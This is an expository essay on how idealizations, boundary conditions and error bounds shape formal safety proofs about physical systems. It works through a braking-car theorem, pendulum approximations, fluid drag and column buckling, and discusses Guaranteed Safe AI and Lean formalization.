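# Modelling judgment in safety proofs about physical systems: idealizations, boundary conditions and error bounds

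## What a safety proof about a physical system assumes

A formal safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will never do a particular harmful thing, detailed enough for a computer to check every step. Software and chip designers have long used such proofs, and their task is comparatively easy because a program is already a formal object. A proof about a physical system, such as a car, a power plant or a robot, is about equations that somebody wrote to describe it. The result applies to the real machine only as far as those equations describe it accurately. People therefore have to decide what the equations leave out, where the system they describe ends, and how far the real machine may depart from them.

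The idea has attracted new attention as a way to make AI systems safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that AI systems as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices should meet standards at least as strict, and that testing alone is not enough to meet them. They give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. The car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only under the same conditions, and this might no longer hold if human drivers start to drive more aggressively around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues want to base the guarantee on an explicit model instead.

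The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings that can be used to predict what would happen if the AI system took a given action. The safety specification states precisely, in the model's terms, what must never happen or must always hold. The verifier produces the guarantee, which is ideally a formal proof that the AI system satisfies the specification in the world model, or failing that, an upper bound on the probability of a violation. For a self-driving car, they envision a specification made of ranked driving rules and a world model that covers the car's components, other road users, the road layout, the weather and the people involved.

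This places heavy demands on the world model, which by their definition should cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the pessimistic side. They note that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, since that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Modellers have to infer such initial and boundary conditions from data.

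Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. If it fails with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, then the specification should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps per second, an hour's drive is 36,000 steps. For the same proof, this lower bound is about 96% if ε is one in a million, but less than 3% if ε is one in ten thousand.

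### Proof assistants and their libraries

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is currently the most widely adopted. A user supplies definitions, a statement and a proof, and Lean's core, the kernel, checks that the statement follows. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, give the example of a particle that consists of a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. Lean can then confirm in a few lines that the kinetic energy ½mv² is never negative. Without the condition on the mass, the theorem would be false and no proof of it would pass.

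Most projects build on existing work. Mathlib, the shared Lean library of checked mathematics, held 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors on 24 September 2026. Physlib aims to be the equivalent library for physics. It grew out of the earlier projects PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo, and its material ranges from basic electromagnetism to string theory and quantum information. Its community is smaller than Mathlib's, and it has no counterpart to the Mathlib Initiative, which hires people to help review contributions.

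An autoformalizer is an AI system that turns ordinary language or textbook mathematics into formal definitions, statements and proofs. AI is well suited to finding the proofs because Lean, a proof assistant, checks each attempt quickly and reliably. But no program can check whether a formal definition captures what a physicist meant, so the AI system gets no comparable feedback on definitions, and Krippendorf and colleagues find current models more brittle at writing them.

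### A car that must stop before an obstacle

A small example shows the form of a safety theorem about a physical system. A car travels along a straight line at speed v. At time zero, an obstacle comes into view at distance d ahead. The car keeps its speed for a reaction time r, then brakes with constant deceleration b until it stops. The specification is that the car never passes the obstacle.

*Theorem.* Let v ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and b > 0. If d ≥ v²/(2b) + vr, the car's position never exceeds d.

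*Proof.* During the reaction time the car covers a distance vr. After it has braked for a time s, its speed is v − bs, so it stops at s = v/b. While braking it covers v·(v/b) − ½b·(v/b)² = v²/(2b). Its speed is never negative, so it never gets farther than its stopping point, vr + v²/(2b), which is at most d by assumption.

The condition is also necessary, because with a smaller d the car reaches the obstacle while still moving. If the two sides are equal, the car reaches the obstacle at zero speed. Whoever writes the specification decides whether contact at zero speed counts as a violation, and a strict inequality would exclude such contact.

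The table below uses a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h) and round values for braking and reaction time, which were chosen to simplify the arithmetic and are not measurements. The last column gives the speed at which the car would hit the obstacle if it kept only the required distance but actually braked at 4 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 s. This speed is the square root of v² − 2b(d − vr), which follows from the same equations.

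| Assumed braking b | Assumed reaction time r | Required distance | Speed at impact if really b = 4 m/s², r = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 0 s | 25 m | 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) |
| 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 35 m | 14.1 m/s (51 km/h) |
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 60 m | no impact |

All three distances follow with equal rigour from the same theorem, which Lean would need to check only once. An engineer who programs the car to keep 25 m has a valid proof, but the car would still crash at 60 km/h under the conditions in the last column.

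The assumptions that affect the result are of several kinds. One kind is an idealization, which deliberately leaves out or distorts a feature of the real system. Setting r to zero is an idealization because it leaves out the time the car needs to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes, during which it travels 10 m at this speed. Treating the car as a point and assuming that the brakes reach full force at once are also idealizations.

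The assumption that the obstacle stands still is a boundary condition, in the broad sense that includes what a model assumes about the surroundings. If the obstacle instead approaches at 5 m/s, it covers 27.5 m in the 5.5 s the car takes to stop with the cautious values in the bottom row. The 60 m gap is then far too short, although nothing about the car has changed.

The step from 8 to 4 m/s² can serve as an error bound, which is a number that the difference between the model and the real system is claimed never, or only rarely, to exceed. Suppose the model's nominal deceleration is 8 m/s², and an engineer claims that the real value never falls short of this by more than 4 m/s². The theorem should then use b = 4 m/s². This is sound even if the real deceleration fluctuates, because a car that always brakes at least as hard as b needs a distance of at most v²/(2b) to stop from speed v. The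 safety of the real car then depends on the engineer's claim, which the theorem gives no evidence for. In practice the categories also overlap, since a figure of 4 m/s² may reflect a wet road, which is a fact about the surroundings, as much as variation in the brakes.

The variables b and r appear explicitly in the theorem, but the stationary obstacle appears only in that d is a constant. The point-like car and the instant brakes are part of the definition of position. Someone who reads only the list of hypotheses will miss these three assumptions. A silent assumption is a modelling choice that nobody states to the person who relies on the result, and a fully formal proof can contain many of them.

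### What a checked proof leaves open

Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions that a checked proof makes it easy to run together:

- Does the proof establish the formal statement?
- Does the statement faithfully express the intended physics?
- Are the assumptions appropriate for the system under study?

A proof assistant checks only whether the proof establishes the statement, and a bug in its code can make that check wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes one such bug, since patched. Checking that a conclusion follows from the model is called verification. Validation means checking, by measurement, that the model describes the real system well enough for its purpose. For the car, that would mean braking hard on wet roads with worn tyres and recording the deceleration. A knowledgeable reader has to judge whether the formal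 statement expresses the intended physics. Krippendorf and colleagues call this logical validation, to distinguish it from experimental validation.

Verification is worthwhile because it can expose errors in published results. A widely cited 2006 paper gave a condition for the stability of the two-Higgs-doublet model in particle physics, and twenty years later a formalization in Lean showed that the condition missed edge cases. But it is easy to write a formal statement that passes the checker and means much less than its name suggests. Krippendorf and colleagues warn of theorems that sound like physical results but whose proofs only unfold a definition that already contains the result.

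Suppose that an author defines the car's stopping distance as v²/(2b) + vr, defines "safe" to mean that d is at least the stopping distance, and then proves that the car is safe whenever d ≥ v²/(2b) + vr. Lean accepts the proof immediately, but nothing in it concerns motion. If the author also forgets to require b > 0, the definition gives a car with no brakes a stopping distance of vr, because Lean by convention defines division of a real number by zero as zero. At 20 m/s with a reaction time of half a second, that distance is 10 m.

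An author who instead derives the position from the speed, as the proof above does, is protected from omitting the condition on b. If the speed after braking for a time s is v − bs, or zero once that turns negative, then a car with b = 0 rolls on forever, so the theorem is false without the condition and Lean will not accept any proof of it. Test cases can also catch the mistake. In many physics projects, reviewers accept a definition only after its author has proved that it behaves correctly in known special cases and limits, and checking b = 0 would have exposed the bad definition at once. These tests help to show that the formula means what its author intended, but they don't show whether the brakes of an actual car deliver 4 m/s².

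### Is the model the hard part, or the mathematics?

The thesis under examination is that choosing the model is the hard part of a safety proof. On this view, choosing the idealizations, boundary conditions and error bounds takes judgment that no library of theorems contains, and the proof that follows is comparatively routine. The stopping car example fits this view because its proof takes only school calculus, and the whole difference between 25 m and 60 m comes from two numbers that somebody had to choose.

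Krippendorf and colleagues write that in physics the hardest part of formalization is often working out what to formalize, which lends the thesis some support. Their reason is narrower than the thesis, though. Physicists do not write their results as definitions and theorems, so someone first has to extract these from the text. An autoformalizer might conceivably overcome this difficulty of translation without addressing whether a model suits a particular car on a particular road.

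The rival view is that the bottleneck is missing formal mathematics. Engineers already have equations, tables of material properties and rules about when each model applies. Generations of people made the necessary judgments, tested them against experience and wrote them down, but not in a form that a proof assistant can use. The history of bridges gives this view some support. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade, so someone designing an ordinary bridge today does not have to invent its idealizations.

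Formalization has also been slow and expensive enough to be a bottleneck. A step that takes one line on paper could take a day to write in Lean, and even a familiar calculation may need long preparation if Lean's library lacks the concepts it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that strong guarantees for fairly simple properties of software require highly specialised labour. They hope to automate much of that labour by training an AI system on the whole literature of mathematics and computer science.

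The example of the stopping car can't settle whether the obstacle is missing mathematics or the choice of model, because its mathematics is easy by design. A proof about the airflow over a wing, or about a neural network that steers the car, might fail for lack of theorems long before anyone could debate its assumptions. The two views differ on what would happen once those theorems existed. If missing mathematics is the obstacle, safety proofs for physical systems should then become routine. If the choice of model is the obstacle, the result will be many conditional theorems whose conditions nobody has examined. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that a world model just moves the difficulty elsewhere. They argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit, though the stopping car example suggests that it does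 so only in part.

### Proofs are getting cheap

Until recently the disagreement mattered little in practice, because the proofs took more work than almost anyone could put in. That changed after 7 August 2026, when a small team at the AI company Anthropic started dozens of agents, all running its Claude model, on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. A community effort to formalize it began in 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years. Claude took 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, and its proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

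A technical companion, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, reports 29,511 theorems and says that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic is the only source for this division of labour. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads the community effort, which had £1 million over five years, compiled the code and ran an independent checker on it. He confirms in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the proof holds up. He thinks it tells mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem, which hardly anyone doubted, but a good deal about what autoformalization can now do.

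Formalizing a proof does not always take a large budget. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers took three days and used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. AI systems are also formalizing new results. Krippendorf and colleagues mention a proof from OpenAI, with a Lean formalization, that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, a standard model of fluid flow, can blow up, meaning that some quantity in them grows without limit in finite time. No quantity in real water does that, so the theorem marks a place where the equations stop describing the fluid.

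The Fermat result is not evidence that safety proofs about cars are close behind. Its goal was one line long and centuries old, and a program could confirm that it matched the statement already in Mathlib. That line mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so none of the definitions Claude wrote along the way could change what the theorem means. A bad one would have been of no use. In a safety theorem, the world model is part of the statement, so a bad definition changes the meaning and may well make the proof easier, as the car without brakes showed. There is no agreed formal statement of how a car behaves on a wet road for a program to compare a model with.

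Krippendorf and colleagues observe that when a proof arrives quickly, there is very little pressure on anyone to read it, and that code that compiles makes people overconfident. People can rely on Fermat's Last Theorem without reading 13 million lines of proof, because the checker verifies the proof and the statement fits on one line. The checker can verify a safety proof for a self-driving car just as well, but someone still has to read the statement, including every definition in the world model.

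## Idealization: deciding what to leave out

The definitions in a world model contain only what its author put in, so to judge the omissions a reader has to know how modellers decide that they can ignore an effect. The model of the stopping car omits almost everything about a real car, including air resistance, the slope of the road and the heating of the brakes. Some of these omissions are harmless, but others could lead to a fatal crash.

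### Comparing magnitudes

Modellers usually start by estimating the size of an effect relative to the effects they intend to keep. Suppose the car weighs 1,500 kg and brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s. Its brakes exert 6,000 N, while air resistance on a typical car at that speed is about 160 N, less than 3% of the braking force. This ratio is dimensionless, meaning the units cancel, so it is the same in newtons or pounds. A modeller who can tolerate an error of a few percent may leave out air resistance.

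If the road slopes downhill by 5%, gravity pulls the car forward with about 740 N, or 12% of the braking force, and the deceleration falls to about 3.5 m/s². The 60 m gap from the earlier example is enough on flat ground, but on this slope the car reaches the obstacle at 7 m/s (25 km/h). The impact speed is high for a 12% effect because the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance, so a car with 12% of its braking distance still to go has 35% of its initial speed left.

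Air resistance and slope also differ in the direction of their effects. Unless a tailwind is faster than the car, air resistance helps the car stop, so a theorem that ignores it errs on the side of caution, and the author does not need to know how strong it is. A slope can either help the car stop or make stopping harder. In most of physics, a modeller cares mainly about the size of an omitted effect, but in a safety proof its direction matters just as much. An author may drop even a large effect if it can only make the system safer.

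### The pendulum and its regime of validity

A pendulum shows how the remaining steps work, because physicists know the exact answer and can compare the simplified one with it. A weight hangs on a string of length L and swings under gravity g. If θ is the angle between the string and the vertical, Newton's second law gives

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ.

No combination of elementary functions solves this equation. For small angles in radians, however, sin θ is close to θ, and the equation θ″ = −(g/L) θ has a simple solution that repeats after a time T₀ = 2π√(L/g). This is the school formula for the period, in which the width of the swing does not appear. The true period depends on the largest angle θ₀ that the pendulum reaches:

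T = T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …).

As the swings shrink toward zero, the true period approaches T₀. The table shows the error the simplification introduces when the swings are not small.

| Largest angle | Force overstated at that angle by | True period longer than T₀ by | T₀ too short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 20° | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 45° | 11% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
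| 90° | 57% | 18% | 15% |

The error in the force is a poor guide to the error in the period. At 20°, the relative error in the period is less than half that in the force, because the period depends on the square root of the force and the approximate force is more accurate over the rest of the swing.

A modeller who needs the period to within 1% can use the school formula for swings of up to about 23°. That range is the formula's regime of validity, meaning the conditions in which it is accurate enough for its purpose. The range changes with the purpose. A 20° swing is within the range for calculating the period, but the formula soon becomes useless for predicting where the weight is at a given moment, because the pendulum falls behind the prediction by 0.8% of a cycle every cycle. After about 65 cycles, a little over two minutes for a string one metre long, the formula puts the weight at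 the wrong end of its swing. Bounding an error that grows with time requires separate methods.

The comparison also shows which refinements are worth making. Treating the weight as a point is another idealization, and for a ball with a radius of 2 cm on a one-metre string, it changes the calculated period by about 0.008%. This is roughly a hundredth of the small-angle error at 20°, so modelling the ball's shape is wasted effort if we keep the small-angle formula.

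An author can write a regime of validity into a theorem. For instance, one can prove that if θ₀ is positive and at most 0.4 radians (about 23°), then T lies between T₀ and 1.0102 T₀. Anyone who applies this theorem in Lean has to prove that the angle is at most 0.4, so nobody can apply it by accident to a 90° swing. Krippendorf and colleagues ask that any formal statement containing an approximation make clear what is approximate and what the statement establishes within that approximation, and this theorem does both. They advise against adding physical assumptions to Lean as axioms instead. Lean accepts axioms everywhere without proof, and two that contradict each other would undermine every later result.

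But T and T₀ are both periods of mathematical pendulums, which have no air around them and strings that don't stretch. The theorem bounds the difference between a rough model and a finer one, and someone still has to compare the finer one with a real pendulum.

### A tiny term that cannot be dropped

With the pendulum, a smaller dropped term means a smaller error. Fluids provide the classic case where this fails. For a steady flow, the Navier–Stokes equations in dimensionless form are

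(u·∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re) ∇²u,

together with the condition that the fluid keeps its volume. Here u is the velocity of the fluid and p its pressure. The last term represents viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow more slowly than water. The Reynolds number Re is the speed times the size of the body divided by the viscosity of the fluid, and it measures how strongly the fluid's inertia outweighs its friction. For a ball 10 cm wide in air moving at 20 m/s, Re is about 130,000. The viscous term therefore carries a factor of less than one in a hundred thousand, and by the method of comparing magnitudes it should go.

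In 1752 Jean le Rond d'Alembert published the embarrassing consequence. Without viscosity, a body in a steady, smooth flow feels no drag at all. For a ball, the theory puts the pressure on the surface, relative to the pressure far away, at

½ρU² (1 − (9/4) sin² φ),

where ρ is the density of the fluid, U its speed and φ the angle from the foremost point. The formula gives the same pressure at the back of the ball as at the matching point on the front, so the two pushes cancel. A real ball of this size feels a drag of about 0.9 N. An engineer who relied on the frictionless model could prove, without any mathematical error, that a steady wind never pushes over a tower.

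Ludwig Prandtl explained the discrepancy in 1904. Real fluid sticks to a surface, so at the ball its speed relative to the ball is zero. Only the viscous term contains second derivatives of the velocity. Without them, the equation has too few degrees of freedom to satisfy the sticking condition, so the frictionless fluid slides along the ball. In the real flow, the speed climbs from zero to nearly its full value U within a thin boundary layer. If the layer has thickness δ, the second derivative there is about U/δ². The viscous term is then comparable to the inertial term when νU/δ² is about U²/L, where ν is the viscosity and L the size of the body. This gives δ ≈ L/√Re, which is about 0.3 mm for the ball.

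The term is tiny almost everywhere but large in that thin layer, which controls the flow behind the ball. Friction slows the fluid in the layer until it can no longer move forward against the rising pressure at the rear. The flow then separates from the surface and leaves a low-pressure wake, which causes most of the drag. Lowering the viscosity does not restore the frictionless answer. The drag coefficient of a smooth ball (its drag divided by ½ρU² and by its frontal area) stays near 0.5 from a Reynolds number of about 1,000 to about 200,000. It then drops to between 0.1 and 0.2 when the layer becomes turbulent, but no experiment has shown it approaching zero.

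The quadratic equation 0.001x² + x − 1 = 0 shows the same behaviour. Its solutions are x ≈ 0.999 and x ≈ −1,001. If one drops the first term because its coefficient is small, the remaining equation gives x = 1, which is close to 0.999, but the other solution disappears. Mathematicians call this a singular perturbation. A modeller therefore has to consider what a term does in the equation as well as how large it is. Dropping a term that contains the highest derivative always deserves suspicion, because the equation can then no longer satisfy all its boundary conditions.

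Frictionless theory predicts the pressure and lift on a slender wing quite well at small angles of attack, as long as the boundary layer stays attached. Whether viscosity matters depends on the body and the quantity being predicted, not on the Reynolds number alone.

### Three philosophical accounts

Some of the distinctions philosophers of science have drawn between such simplifications bear directly on what a proof can use. Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985) names the practice after Galileo, who began his study of falling bodies by ignoring air resistance. McMullin was mainly interested in how the omitted details are later restored. Newton could treat the Sun as fixed and the planets as points, then add the Sun's motion and the planets' pull on each other. If each restored detail brings the predictions closer to observation, this suggests that the original model was partly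 right about the world. The series for the pendulum's period is a correction of this kind.

McMullin's account suggests a test for safety proofs: the author should be able to say how to put the omitted effect back and what the theorem then becomes. This is easy for the slope, where replacing b with b minus the pull of gravity per kilogram increases the required gap from 60 m to 67 m. For the frictionless ball, nobody can get the drag by adding a small correction to the frictionless flow, which should make the author wary of that idealization.

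McMullin also separated features that a modeller knows to be relevant but simplifies anyway from features that the modeller leaves unspecified because they seem irrelevant. A modeller can write down a deliberate simplification but will probably never mention a feature they consider irrelevant, so unstated assumptions in a proof are likely to come from features of the second kind.

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg sorted simplifications by the modeller's reason for making them. He kept the term Galilean idealization for distortions that make a calculation feasible and that scientists expect to remove as mathematics and computers improve. Minimalist idealization keeps only the few causes that produce a phenomenon, and scientists don't plan to add the rest. The Ising model of magnetism, for example, reduces each atom to an arrow that points up or down and interacts only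 with its neighbours. In multiple-models idealization, scientists such as weather forecasters use several incompatible models because no single model serves all their purposes.

The reason for an idealization matters in a proof. A Galilean idealization simplifies a more accurate model that exists or is expected, so the author can try to bound the difference between the two. A minimalist model may explain why magnets lose their magnetism when heated, but it isn't designed to give the right temperature for a particular piece of iron, so it makes a poor basis for a numerical guarantee. Multiple models are awkward to combine in a proof assistant. An engineer might use frictionless flow for the lift of a wing and viscous flow for its drag. If the two sets of assumptions contradict each other, a theorem that takes both as hypotheses is trivially true, because no system satisfies both. The engineer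 can instead prove the specification separately in each model, but then has to argue that each model is accurate for the part of the question it is used for.

John Norton's *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) distinguishes the two terms by what a statement refers to. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system, while an idealization is a second system, usually fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. The word idealization has a wider meaning elsewhere in this discussion. For a stone falling through thin air, "its speed after t seconds is roughly gt" is an approximation because it describes that stone. "A stone in a vacuum has speed gt" is exactly true of a different stone, which is the idealization.

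The distinction matters when one takes a limit. Norton's example is a ball of radius 1 stretched along one axis into an ever longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape approaches an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, for which the ratio is exactly 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for very long ellipsoids therefore gives an answer about 15% too low, however long they are. Similarly, drag at zero viscosity differs from the value it approaches as viscosity shrinks.

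In Norton's terms, every theorem about a world model is a theorem about a second, fictitious system. If the model represents a car as a point moving along a line, the theorem is exactly true of the point. To apply it to the car, the author has to add an approximation, namely that the car's real position differs from its position in the model by at most a stated number of metres. Norton's ellipsoids show why the author can't assume this merely because the fictitious system is the limit of realistic ones.

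### When water stops being a continuum

The Navier–Stokes equations idealize a fluid as a continuum with a definite velocity at every point. Water actually consists of molecules, about 33 per cubic nanometre, each moving at hundreds of metres per second. The velocity at a point in the equations stands for an average over a small region. The random motion of the molecules shifts this average by less than a ten-millionth of a metre per second in a cube one millimetre wide, but by about 2 m/s in a cube ten nanometres wide, so at that smaller scale there is no smooth velocity for the equations to describe.

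This matters for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced equations can blow up in finite time. In these equations an external force acts on the fluid, and whoever constructs the solution may choose that force. Because OpenAI produced both the proof and its Lean formalization, it is safer to call the result claimed until outside mathematicians confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The consequences for water are the same whether or not they confirm it.

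For a solution to blow up, the fluid's speed has to grow without limit somewhere, and the flow has to vary over ever shorter distances. The equations stop describing real water accurately well before that. In their usual form, they treat water as incompressible, an approximation that breaks down as the flow nears the speed of sound in water, about 1,500 m/s. They also treat water as continuous, which fails as the distances shrink towards a few nanometres. The blow-up theorem can therefore be true of the equations and have no bearing on what happens in a pipe. A proof that solutions always stay smooth would not have shown that real water follows the equations either.

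A blow-up theorem affects how to write a safety proof about a fluid. Suppose the proof begins "let u be a smooth solution for all time". For some forces no such solution may exist, and the safety proof then covers nothing in those cases. It is safer to state the regime of validity in the hypotheses, for example by claiming the conclusion only while the speed stays below 100 m/s and the flow does not vary noticeably over distances of less than a micrometre. Krippendorf and colleagues note that such hypotheses separate the task of deriving consequences from some conditions from the task of showing that a model satisfying those conditions exists. Engineers must then make sure that the water in their pipe stays within the limits.

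### Do engineering models follow from fundamental physics?

The small-angle formula simplifies Newton's laws, and the Navier–Stokes equations simplify the motion of molecules. If every engineering model followed from a deeper theory by steps with known errors, we could choose a model largely by derivation. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, denied that anything like this is available. He wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete symbolic rule sets, so nobody can deduce strong guarantees about the world from them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, counts his post as one of the two most substantive critiques.

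Dickson concludes that we can at best hope for a guarantee about a rough approximation of a system's behaviour over a short period. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool, PropCheck, to show that the onboard software of the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021, would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof left out the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. He finds the gap between model and system even wider in biology. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

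One comment under the post objects that this asks for far more than the proposals need, since proving that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens does not require simulating a human body. The objection is fair, and it shows how much the specification determines what a model may leave out. The narrower specification makes the proof feasible because the proof no longer has to model biology. However, choosing which pathogens to rule out still requires biology, and the proof does not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody thought to include.

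Dickson's premise about physics drew a sharper dispute, with the freezing of water as the test case. One side holds that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together give physicists the complete rules for everyday matter. These theories hold up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. On this view, each simplification between those theories and an engineer's equations leaves out something specific for a reason physicists can state, and a sceptic can always put it back and calculate more accurately.

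A model of water can leave out the weak nuclear force, which only causes certain radioactive decays. It can also leave out gravity between molecules, because the hydrogen bond between two neighbouring water molecules is about 10³² times stronger. The strong nuclear force holds quarks together in protons and neutrons, which form nuclei. Supercomputers can calculate the mass of a proton fairly well from the theory of this force, but they cannot yet do the same for an oxygen nucleus with its 16 protons and neutrons, so physicists use an approximate theory of nuclei. That leaves nuclei, electrons and light, which quantum electrodynamics describes. Two very different ways of measuring its basic constant agree to about one part in a hundred million. A new force strong enough to shift the freezing point of water would almost certainly have shown up in such measurements.

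The other side replies that physicists don't work their way up from the lower level like this. They make one set of simplifications for optical fibres, another for friction and another for semiconductors, and no general method leads from the lower level to the higher. Mostly they measure at the higher level and fit a model to the results, which is often more accurate than any model they could build from the lower level. Someone who knew quantum field theory perfectly but had never seen ice could not work out how water freezes into its many forms of ice under pressure, because only experiments show which approximations to try. Where engineers lack a good model of an effect, they overbuild so that the effect does not matter.

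The two sides disagree less about water than it seems. The argument from fundamental physics establishes that the rules exist, and it gives good reason to think that a computer of unlimited power, given only the Standard Model, would get the freezing point right. The defender who worked through the water example claims no more than that, and leans towards the sceptics on formal verification. Another defender goes further, holding that engineers have already grounded their models in fundamental physics through experiments and formal arguments, so a proof assistant can certify designs once someone has formalized those models. The narrower argument helps someone writing a safety proof because it removes the worry that an unknown force might invalidate a model of a car, and it justifies some omissions by enormous margins.

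It does not give a bound on the error of the model the engineer actually uses, and the wider claim needs one. For example, physicists for decades calculated a semiconductor's band gap, the energy that frees an electron to carry current, using density functional theory, an approximate method that starts from quantum mechanics. Its standard versions give roughly half the measured band gap for silicon. The defender who used the water example cites these errors as evidence that nobody tuned the method to get the right answer. That seems right, but the derivation came without an error bound, and people learned the size of the error by measuring silicon.

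The sceptics are therefore right about how people justify models today, but that doesn't make proof hopeless. As Krippendorf and colleagues point out, a formalization can start from the equations of a particular model and prove a conditional result, even if nobody has derived those equations from a deeper theory. Others can later prove that the equations follow from such a theory in some limit. Until then, measurements have to support the equations, whose regime of validity extends about as far as the measurements do.

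Freezing water also shows that a sound simplification may need little fundamental physics. Clean droplets of water can stay liquid down to almost −40 °C because they contain no dust on which ice could start to form, and nobody can predict exactly when the water in a given pipe will freeze. An engineer who wants to prove that the pipe won't burst can assume that water freezes at 0 °C. Dissolved salt, moderate pressure and a lack of dust all lower the temperature at which ice forms, so ignoring them errs on the cautious side. The assumption fails above about 6,000 times atmospheric pressure, where water can freeze at temperatures above 0 °C, but no household pipe comes near that pressure. For a machine that depends on ice forming, such as an ice store that cools a building, the same assumption errs on the dangerous side.

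## Boundary conditions: deciding where the system ends

An equation of motion gives a falling stone's acceleration, but predicting where the stone lands also requires its initial conditions, which are its starting position and velocity. Modelling an object that extends through space requires boundary conditions as well, which state what happens at the object's edges. A boundary condition replaces everything outside the system with a short statement.

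Take a metal rod with insulated sides. If u is the temperature at position x and time t, the heat equation is

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²,

where α measures how quickly heat spreads through the metal. To predict u, one needs the temperature along the whole rod at the start and a condition at each end. For example, an end may stay at a fixed temperature, or it may be insulated, so that no heat flows through it and ∂u/∂x is zero there.

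### What mathematics can check

Mathematicians call such a problem well-posed if it meets three requirements that Jacques Hadamard set out in the early twentieth century: a solution exists, there is only one, and it depends continuously on the data. Continuous dependence means that a small enough change in the initial and boundary conditions changes the solution only slightly.

Each requirement can fail for the rod. Suppose we want the temperature after it has stopped changing. If both ends are insulated and we forget the initial condition, any constant temperature solves the equation, so the solution is not unique. If an electric current also heats the rod from within, no steady temperature exists, because the heat cannot get out.

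Continuous dependence fails if we try to calculate yesterday's temperatures from today's. Heat flow smooths out fine ripples in the temperature much faster than broad ones. In the time a broad ripple loses a tenth of its height, a ripple ten times finer shrinks by a factor of nearly 38,000. Running the equation backwards multiplies the fine ripple by the same factor, so a measurement error of a thousandth of a degree can grow to nearly 38 degrees.

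A proof assistant can check a proof that a problem is well-posed, but only an inspection of the physical system can show whether the boundary conditions match it. Suppose a rod starts at 20 °C and one end is then kept at 100 °C. The temperature at the middle climbs towards 60 °C if the other end stays at 20 °C, and towards 100 °C if the other end is insulated. Both problems are well-posed, but a specification that the middle must stay below 80 °C can be proved for the first and is false for the second.

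### A column and its joints

The effect can be much larger in a building. A slender column under too heavy a load buckles, which means that it suddenly bows sideways. Let P be the load, L the column's length and y its sideways deflection at height x. The column's resistance to bending is EI, where E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. If both ends are pinned, meaning that they can rotate but not move sideways, then

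EI y″ = −P y, with y = 0 at both ends.

The straight column, y = 0, is always an equilibrium solution. It is the only one until the load P reaches π²EI/L², when a bowed solution, y = A sin(πx/L), also appears, so buckling is a failure of uniqueness.

Other joints change the boundary conditions and therefore the load. A column fixed at the bottom and free at the top bends like one half of a pinned column twice as long, so it buckles at a quarter of the load. If both ends are fixed, so that they can neither rotate nor move sideways, the middle half bends like a pinned column of length L/2, and the load is four times as large. Engineers combine these cases in one formula,

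P = π²EI/(KL)²,

in which K depends only on the ends. The table applies it to a solid round steel bar, 4 m long and 5 cm thick, with E = 200 GPa.

| Ends of the bar | K | Buckling load | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom fixed, top free | 2 | 9.5 kN | 1 tonne |
| Both pinned | 1 | 38 kN | 3.9 tonnes |
| Both fixed | 0.5 | 151 kN | 15 tonnes |

The largest load is 16 times the smallest, although the bar, the steel and the theorem are the same. An engineer who assumes fixed ends can prove that the bar carries 10 tonnes. If the ends are really pinned, the bar buckles under less than half that load.

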